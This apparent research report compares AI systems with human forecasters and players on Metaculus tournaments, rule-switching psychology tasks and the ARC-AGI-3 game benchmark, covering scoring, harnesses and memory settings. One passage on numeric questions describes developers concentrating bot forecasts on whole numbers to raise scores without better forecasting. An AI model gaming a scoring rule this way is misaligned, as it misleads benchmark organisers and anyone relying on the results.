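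Better models probably helped too. Nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered a survey used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for their final forecasts, although the survey's correlations were not significant after correction for the number of tests. Metaculus also ran eight models at two levels of reasoning each, and the higher level did better in all eight comparisons. The choice of search provider made no clear difference.

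People made all of these improvements by building new models and rewriting software, and outside developers could change their bots during the season. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged all season, so they could adapt only through retrieval and in-context learning. The rise from −20 to nearly zero is therefore evidence about AI systems together with the people who maintain them, and does not show that a bot left alone for a year would keep up with a changing world.

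### Individual rankings and types of question

When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros individually on the shared spring questions, Pros took nine of the top ten places. GreeneiBot2 came tenth, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. In summer, Pros held six of the top ten places, including the first four.

Individual Pros could do this well even though the teams were almost level, because pooling improved the bots' scores. Against the Pro team, the best single bot in spring scored −4.51, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25. The evidence for parity is therefore weaker for any single bot than for a team of them.

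The individual rankings are also less reliable than the team result, because with so many entrants, luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place. The interval for the top Pro's average score was 18.9 to 31.7, which overlaps widely with GreeneiBot2's interval of 14.4 to 26.5. Ranking by total points also penalises missed questions. Another Preseen bot had a higher average than six of the ten Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions.

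The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric questions. A year earlier, it had been far behind on all three. Metaculus warns against giving these figures much weight because the samples are small. Only nine questions were multiple-choice, so a single one could account for the entire multiple-choice deficit. If the bots had given the right answer a 35% probability on one question and the Pros 55%, the bots would have lost 45 points, or 5 points averaged over nine questions.

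The bots' lead on numeric questions may also come partly from how they enter forecasts. Pros shape their distributions by clicking on a screen, while bots submit exact numbers. When the answer was a count, such as aircraft deliveries, some developers used this to put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without better forecasting. Metaculus converted such questions to a different format when it noticed. Its software also rejects extremely bad numeric forecasts, so the bots avoid the penalty for their worst errors, but the human interface prevents such errors too.

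### Why pooling every bot made the forecast worse

Averaging forecasts usually helps because different forecasters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the best bot alone. Beyond ten, each added bot made the team worse on average, until performance levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

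Metaculus explains that the gains from adding bots shrink quickly and vanish once the added bots are less skilled. A median protects against a few wild forecasts, but not against a majority that is wrong in the same direction. Suppose ten bots find a report that a prime minister has resigned, and forecast a 70% to 85% chance of an early election. Thirty weaker bots miss the report and forecast 30% to 45%. The median of the ten is at least 70%, but the median of all forty is at most 45%.

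Weaker bots are also likely to share mistakes, and another copy of the same model adds little new information. In spring, 65 of the entrants were Metaculus's own bots, all using the same prompt, and eleven of these ran on DeepSeek-R1.

Large groups of people can do much better than this. The Community Prediction on Metaculus is a median of all users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. So size alone doesn't make a group worse, but its members need to be reasonably skilled and make different errors.

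### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the platform's most popular tournament for people, with about fifty questions a season. Bots may enter but cannot win prizes, according to an announcement for bot developers (Metaculus, 2026). They compete against anyone who signs up, including some of the site's best forecasters.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July, reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a Preseen bot came third. It calls this a statistical tie because luck plays a large part in any forecasting contest.

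In the summer Cup, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. The bots cassi and manticAI were fourth and fifth, with 557 and 533. The season was still in progress, and later questions could have changed the order. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

Simpler bots do less well, though their results can look impressive. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Metaculus bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd in the spring Cup, ahead of about 97% of the 1,130 human entrants. But most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of them, 33rd place was below the middle.

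The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. It has about half as many questions as the spring Pro comparison, and its field is so large that an unusually lucky entrant can finish first. De Neufville compares Cup results to exhibition matches.

### Robert de Neufville's change of mind

In 2025, De Neufville doubted that language models could compete with the best people, partly in the belief that they were poor at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. One of the two reasons De Neufville gives for changing this view is that the models began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

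The other reason is that de Neufville now considers human judgement less important for forecasting. He still thinks people have a better feel for how things tend to go, which they acquire by living in the world. But people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. It can therefore base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed evidence. For one question in the Cup, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

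This is the opposite of Gigerenzer's argument that people do well under uncertainty because they ignore most of the information available. Both views could be right in different situations, since extra reading helps only if somebody has already published the relevant fact.

De Neufville works with Preseen and chose these examples from its system, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens. De Neufville also lists weaknesses of AI forecasters. They cannot open some web pages that people can read, they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their reasoning, and they miss connections that other forecasters would make.

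### Forecasts that remain poorly tested

The results so far mostly concern clearly worded questions about events in the near future. In its standard prompt, Metaculus advises its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That was sensible advice in spring, when 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. But a forecaster who mostly follows it can score well without being good at spotting when things do change. FutureEval also doesn't require forecasters to update their answers, so, like ForecastBench, it provides little evidence of how quickly they revise them.

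Conditional questions matter to anyone choosing between policies, but they are hard to score because a forecast can't be checked if its condition never comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems worse at these questions, apparently because the systems did not fully understand the concept. According to Alexander, the Institute's experts expect gradual improvement but would not guess whether current systems are better or worse at it than an average smart person.

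Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election and then continues, the economy will tend to be bad after opposition wins, even if the new government does no harm. The Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what the change caused. However, the game's rules stay the same, so these experiments cannot test how forecasters cope when the underlying causes of events change.

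Long-range forecasts can't be scored until the period they cover has passed, and an AI system that makes a twenty-year forecast today will be long obsolete by then. The spring questions in FutureEval, by contrast, all had outcomes by the end of May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the Institute could assess their forecasts on 38 near-term questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate. That result doesn't show how accurate either group will be over several decades, and no AI system took part for comparison.

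Rare events make it hard to tell which forecasters are better, even over short periods. Suppose ten questions each ask about a different disaster, each with a true probability of 3%. One team correctly forecasts 3% and the other forecasts 1%. There is a 74% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the team that understated the risk threefold scores better on every question. A tournament would need many more such questions to identify the better team reliably, but most of the score in current tournaments comes from more ordinary events.

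Finally, a tournament can only include questions that somebody has already thought of. Good Judgment objects that benchmark questions are unlike those of its clients, who ask about novel situations with little data. But even a client who asks a question shows the forecaster where to look. Someone who must estimate the chance that a strike will close a port already knows that a strike is worth considering. In Meehl's story, it would have been harder to notice that the professor's leg mattered before anyone asked about it.

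Tournaments may also lose some of their most surprising cases. In spring, Metaculus cancelled 30 of its 327 questions, and it excluded one of the Pros' questions because an ambiguity made the outcome unclear. Some ambiguities may arise because events unfold in ways the question's author did not foresee. Such questions would test adaptation particularly well, but nobody can score them without a clear outcome.

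## Laboratory tasks in which the rule changes without warning

To forecast an election or an interest-rate decision well, a person or an AI system has to find the right news, know the background, choose sensible probabilities and notice when an old pattern has stopped holding. Tournament scores combine these skills, but some laboratory tasks from psychology isolate the last one. The experimenter sets a hidden rule and decides when it changes, so players have nothing to look up, and they get immediate feedback on each choice. Because researchers know the exact trial on which the rule changed, they can also count how many trials each player takes to recover, which forecasting tournaments don't measure.

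In 2025 and 2026, several research groups gave people and language models the same tasks. The best models did about as well as people at sorting cards by a changing rule. People did better on the other two standard tasks, but many of the models they beat were small or old, or had no chance to reason before answering.

### Three standard tasks

In reversal learning, a player chooses repeatedly among a few options, and the best one changes from time to time. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the best of three options gives a reward on 80% of trials and the other two on 20%, and the best option changes every 15 trials. Because even the best option fails one time in five, a single failure is only weak evidence that the best option has changed.

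People find the task easy when the right option is always rewarded and the wrong one never is. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared people with macaques under these conditions, where the best strategy is to repeat any rewarded choice and switch after any unrewarded one. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%.

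In a restless bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, players choose repeatedly among several options whose payoffs drift constantly. They see only the payoff of the option they choose, so they must sometimes give up a good payoff to check whether another option has improved.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player has to match cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, but isn't told which. The experimenter says only whether each match is right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without notice. Continuing to use the old rule is called perseveration.

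### The learning rate

A simple formula describes how a player might learn in the first two tasks:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the player's estimate of how often an option gives a reward, and r is the latest outcome, 1 for a reward and 0 for none. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest outcome. With α = 1, the new estimate equals the latest outcome, as in the rule that beat Google Flu Trends.

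Suppose an option has long produced a reward 80% of the time, so that the estimate V is 0.8, and the true rate then drops to 20%. If the player sees the option's outcome on every trial, the estimate moves, on average, a fraction α of the way to the new rate on each trial. After n trials, the expected estimate is 0.2 + 0.6(1 − α)ⁿ. It falls to 0.5 after about 7 trials if α is 0.1 and about 2 if α is 0.3.

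The faster learner does worse when nothing has changed. If the option still gives a reward 80% of the time, two failures in a row have a 4% chance of happening and lower the faster learner's estimate from 0.8 to 0.39. The slower learner's estimate drops below 0.5 only after five failures in a row, which have a 0.03% chance of happening.

| Learning rate | Trials to cross 0.5 after the drop | Failures in a row that take V from 0.8 to below 0.5 | Typical error of V when the true rate stays at 80% |
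|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 7 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | about 2 | 2 | 0.17 |

A high learning rate suits a volatile environment, where the payoffs often change, and a low one suits a stable environment with noisy outcomes. A good learner therefore has to estimate the volatility as well as the payoffs.

### How people adjust their learning rate

People adapt fairly well when the rule changes without warning. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, found that people learn faster when the environment is more volatile, and concluded that people assess volatility optimally. An experiment in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* found an average learning rate of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. People can even use two learning rates at once. In *Affective bias as a rational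 response*, participants learned faster from wins than from losses when wins were more volatile, and faster from losses when losses were more volatile.

People are less reliable at recognising noise than volatility. Both produce surprising outcomes, but volatility is a reason to learn faster and noise is a reason to learn more slowly. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, point out that there is less evidence that people respond rationally to noise than to volatility. Someone who mistakes a run of bad luck for a change of rule will learn faster when they should learn more slowly, and may abandon an option that is still the best.

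The average of 0.39 without volatility may be a sign of this. A learner who knew that nothing would change would lower the rate towards zero as evidence accumulated. But everyone has to learn quickly at the start of a task, which also raises the average.

### Card sorting: parity for the best models

Earlier language models were poor at card sorting. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model was far less accurate than people over 102 trials. The models did no better after many turns with a rule than after a few, and gaining experience with a new rule did not make them apply the old one less often.

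Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found nearly the opposite. They tested 120 students and five models from 2024 and early 2025 over 64 rounds. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made significantly more correct matches than the students, while DeepSeek-R1 equalled them. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 both reason before answering, but this gave them no clear advantage over the other models.

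The students made more random errors than perseverative ones, while every model except DeepSeek-R1 made more perseverative ones. The first match after an unannounced change normally follows the old rule, so even a perfect player makes about one perseverative error per change. Because the models made few errors of other kinds, this pattern doesn't show that they were more rigid than the students.

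The models also had help with memory, because their input listed all their previous choices and results, while the students saw one result at a time. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) measured how much such a record helps by testing 11 people with and without one. They compared these people with ten models, which always had the record.

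In this version, the rule changes after five correct matches in a row. For each rule, five is divided by the number of guesses the player needed, and the player's score is the average over all the rules. A player who needs six guesses per rule scores 0.83. Even a perfect player cannot reliably score 1, because each new rule has to be discovered by guessing.

| Player | Text, 3 possible rules | Text, 4 possible rules | Images, 3 possible rules | Images, 4 possible rules |
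|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without a record | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People with a record | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

GPT-5 did better than people who had to rely on memory and slightly worse than people who had the record. Its gap with the people who had the record is at most about 0.03, much smaller than the differences among the 11 people, so the two performed about equally well. With so few people and only three runs per model, the study could easily have missed a small advantage for either side.

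Some of the weaker models drifted away from a rule they had already found, and some went back to rules that the feedback had eliminated. On the text version with three rules, Qwen3-VL-235B chose an eliminated rule 73% of the time, even in its reasoning mode. GLM 4.5V scored 0.77 with three possible rules but 0.31 with four.

### Reversal learning: people infer the switch more often

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a reversal task that separates two ways of adapting. On each trial, the player sees one of four nonsense words, such as "baf" or "zir", and answers left or right. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answer flips for all four words at once. A player might relearn each word separately, making an error on each, or infer from the first error that everything has flipped and get the other three words right immediately.

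Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the player did better than chance on the first new word after the error. The 41 people in the analysis showed inference in a larger share of sessions than the language models, which included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eleven open models from the Llama and Qwen families. When models made the inference, they recovered almost as well, getting about 80% correct on the next trial, compared with over 90% for people.

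The selection of participants favoured the humans. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 people for getting less than 80% of all trials right. Someone who relearns each word separately makes at least four errors in a block of about 23 trials, so their accuracy is at most about 83%, and a few slips would exclude them. The filter therefore removed many of the people least likely to have made the inference. The models only had to do better than chance just before each switch.

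The open models also had no opportunity to reason, because Zeng and Wang took as the answer whichever of "left" and "right" the model assigned a higher probability as the next word. Even so, larger models made the inference more often, and further training on similar sequences raised the open models' accuracy on the first new word from 45% to 77%. This suggests that the weakness isn't inherent to language models.

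Training a model on human behaviour does not reliably teach it to adapt when the rule changes. Centaur is a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including a reversal task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur played such a task, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs not at all. A model can predict people's choices reasonably well by assuming that they will repeat their last one, because they usually do, but a player who always repeated their last choice would never adapt to a reversal.

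### Restless bandits: too little exploration

The clearest human lead comes from *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared data from 31 people with language models that played the same game 15 times each. The game lasts 300 rounds and has four options, which give about 20, 40, 60 and 80 points at the start. These values drift at random but tend towards 50, so the option that starts at 80 gives about 65 points on average after 42 rounds.

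Zhang and colleagues measured regret, the total points a player loses by not always choosing the best option. People had lower regret than all the models and three standard algorithms. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse than people. Reasoning narrowed the gap considerably, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to people.

The models' main weakness was in choosing what to explore. People use directed exploration, which means trying an option because they are unsure how many points it now gives. Zhang and colleagues represent this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated value. Suppose a player expects 60 points from an option they have just tried, and 55, give or take 8, from one they haven't tried for a long time. If the bonus equals the uncertainty, the neglected option's value rises to 63, so the player tries it. The models explored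 more at random. The bonus that best fitted the non-reasoning models' choices was negative, which means those models tended to avoid the options they knew least about.

Many models also committed to a favourite too early. Their tendency to choose the option with the best record peaked around round 50, as if the payoffs were fixed, and they adjusted only after a lot of evidence that the payoffs had changed. In a short game with two options and fixed payoffs, people and models had similarly low regret. This suggests that the changing payoffs caused the difficulty, although the larger number of options in the changing game may have contributed.

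### How far the results apply to newer models

The newest models compared with people in these tasks date from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro in card sorting, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in reversal learning. The best models had already matched people in card sorting, and this probably still holds in December 2026 because newer models are unlikely to be worse at such a simple task. The human lead in the restless bandit is much less likely to have lasted, because it was over models from 2024 and early 2025, several of them small, and reasoning had already removed much of it. The human lead in reversal learning is harder to judge because some of the models were stronger, but the gains from size and training suggest that it has shrunk too.

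These tasks are also narrow. They have few possible rules, and in both card-sorting comparisons the experimenters told the players that the rule could change. It is harder to work out an unfamiliar game, or to play against an opponent who changes tactics in response.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested newer models without any such warning. Each model worked as an agent on scheduling tasks, with three groups of tools that appeared to do the same job. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and the reliable group changed without notice during a 90-turn session.

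| Model | Turns completed, no recent change | Turns completed, after a change to a group that had never worked before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best partly because it hedged by calling several groups of tools in the same turn. This kept the work going but wasted calls. The other three models more often settled into a fixed routine, which failed whenever it left out the group that worked at the time.

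Ye then told the models to reuse the tool that last worked and to change groups after a failure, which is the strategy people follow in the simplest reversal task. On a scale where 1 means using only the reliable group after every change, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two hardly improved. The two stronger models could therefore adapt much better than they did by default. Ye did not test people, who might also be slow to suspect a tool that had worked for the previous 25 turns.

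## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

Players in the laboratory tasks knew their goal, and the hidden rule was usually one of a few possibilities. But players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, aren't told the rules or how to win, so they have to discover both by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, launched the games in March 2026 to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn something new.

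When it launched, ARC-AGI-3 was some of the best evidence that people cope better than AI systems with unfamiliar situations. At least a few people could solve each game, but every game had been too hard for the leading AI models, and the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one of two test set-ups, although people disagree about how much of that score is due to the model itself.

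### The games

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, s5i5, the player clicks on controls that rotate a hub and lengthen or shorten coloured parts.

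The designers tried to exclude anything a player could know from school or other games. There are no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green does not mean "go". Players need only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and bounce off each other, and that some pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers had programs play at random to rule out success by luck. According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), such a program should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the designers were more lenient about the first level.

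The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its annual competition. The 110 unpublished games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones, so studying the public games should help only a little. The AI scores below are for the semi-private games unless stated otherwise.

### How the scoring works

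The score depends on how many actions a player needs, where an action is a move in the game itself. Thinking, taking notes and running code are free. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the player takes a actions, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one who takes 40 actions scores 25%. A player who takes 16 actions would score 156%, but level scores are capped at 115% so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. (The report's formula applies the cap before squaring, but its text applies it to the level score, as here.) An AI system must stop after five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

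Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. The table shows a hypothetical five-level game in which the player gets stuck on the fourth level.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Player's actions | Level score | Contribution to the game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 5.0% |
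| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | unfinished | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | 40 | none | 0% | 0% |

The player scores 20.2% for this game. The first three levels carry 40% of the total weight, so the score could not have exceeded 40% even with perfect efficiency on those levels. The overall result is the average of the scores for all the games.

A low score can therefore result from using too many actions or from failing levels. A system that finished every level of every game, but always took twice as many actions as the baseline, would score 25%. A system that played a quarter of the games perfectly and failed the first level of the rest would get the same score.

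### What the human baseline measures

The foundation, which publishes as ARC Prize, tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It put the number of participants at 486 in its report and 458 in a later article, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. They tried 414 candidate games, from which the foundation selected the 135. In a 90-minute session, each person tried about nine games, with one attempt and about 20 minutes for each. Participants received a fixed fee plus $5 for every game they solved.

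ARC Prize calls the games "100% solvable by humans" because each game had to be completed by at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it. All ten players solved the public game r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Across the 25 public games, ARC Prize's figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of those games, fewer than half of the players finished.

These figures probably understate what people can do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many players gave up long before their time ran out. Players earned $5 for each game they solved and had more games to try, so leaving a hard one could be sensible. But the selection of games favoured people, because ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that too few of them could solve.

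The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-best result. A score of 100% therefore represents the typical successful player, and an ordinary person would score much less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because people solved only 42% of those games.

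After the launch, ARC Prize changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player's result to the median player's. It had found that in at least one game, an unlucky early choice could make the shortest solution impossible, so the second-best result partly measured luck. It also raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores at the time, but they could matter more for a system close to human efficiency. For example, if the second-best player needed 15 actions and the median player 20, a system that took 18 would have scored 69% under the old baseline but would get the maximum under the new one.

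momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the launch claim of "100% human-solvable, <1% AI solved" "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would make people look good. The criticism is partly right, since the human score is 100% by definition and squaring makes any shortfall look bigger. But the gap at launch was too large for the scoring to explain. Even if an average person would have scored only 48%, the best model scored 0.5%.

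### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also lets the model use the memory features its developer built for it. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's published results and from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December.

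| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The July scores come from the official harness used before ARC Prize offered a choice of two. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November, models from three companies had scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

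Astra also learned the games with little trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used about half as many actions per level as the median successful player. (The overall score at that setting was 98.6%. The 99.9% came from a lower one.)

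ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. This surprised the organisers, who had expected that even an AI system that could solve a game would need far more exploration than a person, as programs that search by brute force still do.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

In its July article, OpenAI explains why its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so badly. Before each move, a reasoning model writes private notes interpreting the situation and planning what to do. The official harness deleted these notes after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief comments, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

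The harness also removed the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes up at least one character for each of its 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at no more than about 42 pictures, while some games last hundreds of moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in its input from one move to the next. The second, compaction, replaces an overlong history with a summary so that the model doesn't lose what it learned early on. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

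Sol's weights were the same in both tests, so its official score greatly understated how well it could learn new games. Part of its apparent inability to adapt was a loss of memory.

Astra's results fit this explanation. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including the one with no private reasoning. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. It did better there with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model that cannot reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

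### Notes and programs

Astra's notes also helped. For s5i5, the game with the rotating hub, it invented a shorthand for the position of the hub, the length of each coloured part and the location of each control. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a part. In another game, it kept track of the turn number, its own position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models take such notes, but Astra's were unusually precise and compact.

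Some harnesses also let the model write and run programs. In one, PRO-LONG, Astra began the maze game tu93 by writing a program to find routes. It then added programs to fight guards, predict patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the grid. ARC Prize notes that the human testers had no such tools, or even a scratchpad, so the PRO-LONG result reflects the model and its tools together. Astra scored 99.9% with the simpler Provider Adapter.

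Good software could produce high scores even with older models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Guanning Zeng, Jiani Wang and colleagues describe a harness from July called Schema. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. Schema scored 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the same public games in the official harness. But if a game went badly, Schema replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better score, while the human testers had only one attempt.

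Improvements from a specialised harness may also fail to carry over to other games. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

### The offline competition

ARC Prize's annual competition tests smaller systems, because entrants have no internet access during the evaluation, which rules out the large commercial models. Winners must also publish their code. Faisal reports that a company called Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

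Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest in the summer of 2025, with 12.58% on three hidden games. That entry used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those first in the hope of finding a winning combination.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that forms a hypothesis about a game's rules and tests it with a few moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful code in files it can consult later. The system runs on a single graphics card and uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

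Frieder trained no weights on the test games. One submission switched to a different set of weights after six hours, but these came from earlier training. Everything the system learned about a test game was in its input or its files. This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can adapt to something new, at least for as long as its notes remain available.

### Whether the score belongs to the model or the harness

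ARC Prize originally kept special harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a harness full of strategies for these games also reflects its designers' intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the ideal test to one taken by a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time, without training or tools. OpenAI replied in July that no test measures a model in isolation, because the settings always affect the result.

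According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet then said that a harness built for the benchmark is not allowed, but a general setting available to every customer is acceptable, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. He conceded that this makes comparisons between companies less equal. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of score.

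After Astra's release, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributed the 99.9% score to the harness. Comparing that score with Sol's 7.8% is misleading, because the harness changed along with the model. With similar minimal harnesses, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a very large improvement.

The Standard harness score is better for comparing one company's model with another's, but the Provider Adapter score is fairer for comparing AI systems with people, because the human testers could remember their plans from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games, and developers offer the same memory features for ordinary work. The designers of a harness like Schema, by contrast, decided in advance that writing the rules as a program was a good way to play.

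The best models now do well with either harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the Standard harness, far above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester, even though the model played harder games. The comparison is rough because many testers gave up early and there is no published average for people on the semi-private games. Still, these results make it hard to argue that an ordinary person learns such games better than the best AI systems.

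### Practice on similar games

It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were to the models. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The model would then be good at such games without necessarily adapting better to anything else.

ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, in which the player has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although its instructions didn't mention the code or the benchmark. The model had probably seen many such puzzles in training.

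The unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so a model could not solve them by remembering solutions. General practice at exploring coloured grids might still help, as experience with video games probably helped some of the human testers. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that Astra's way of modelling the games is impressive but says that nobody knows how robust it is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

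### What the games cost to play

The score does not account for the cost of thinking between moves. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per game before bonuses.

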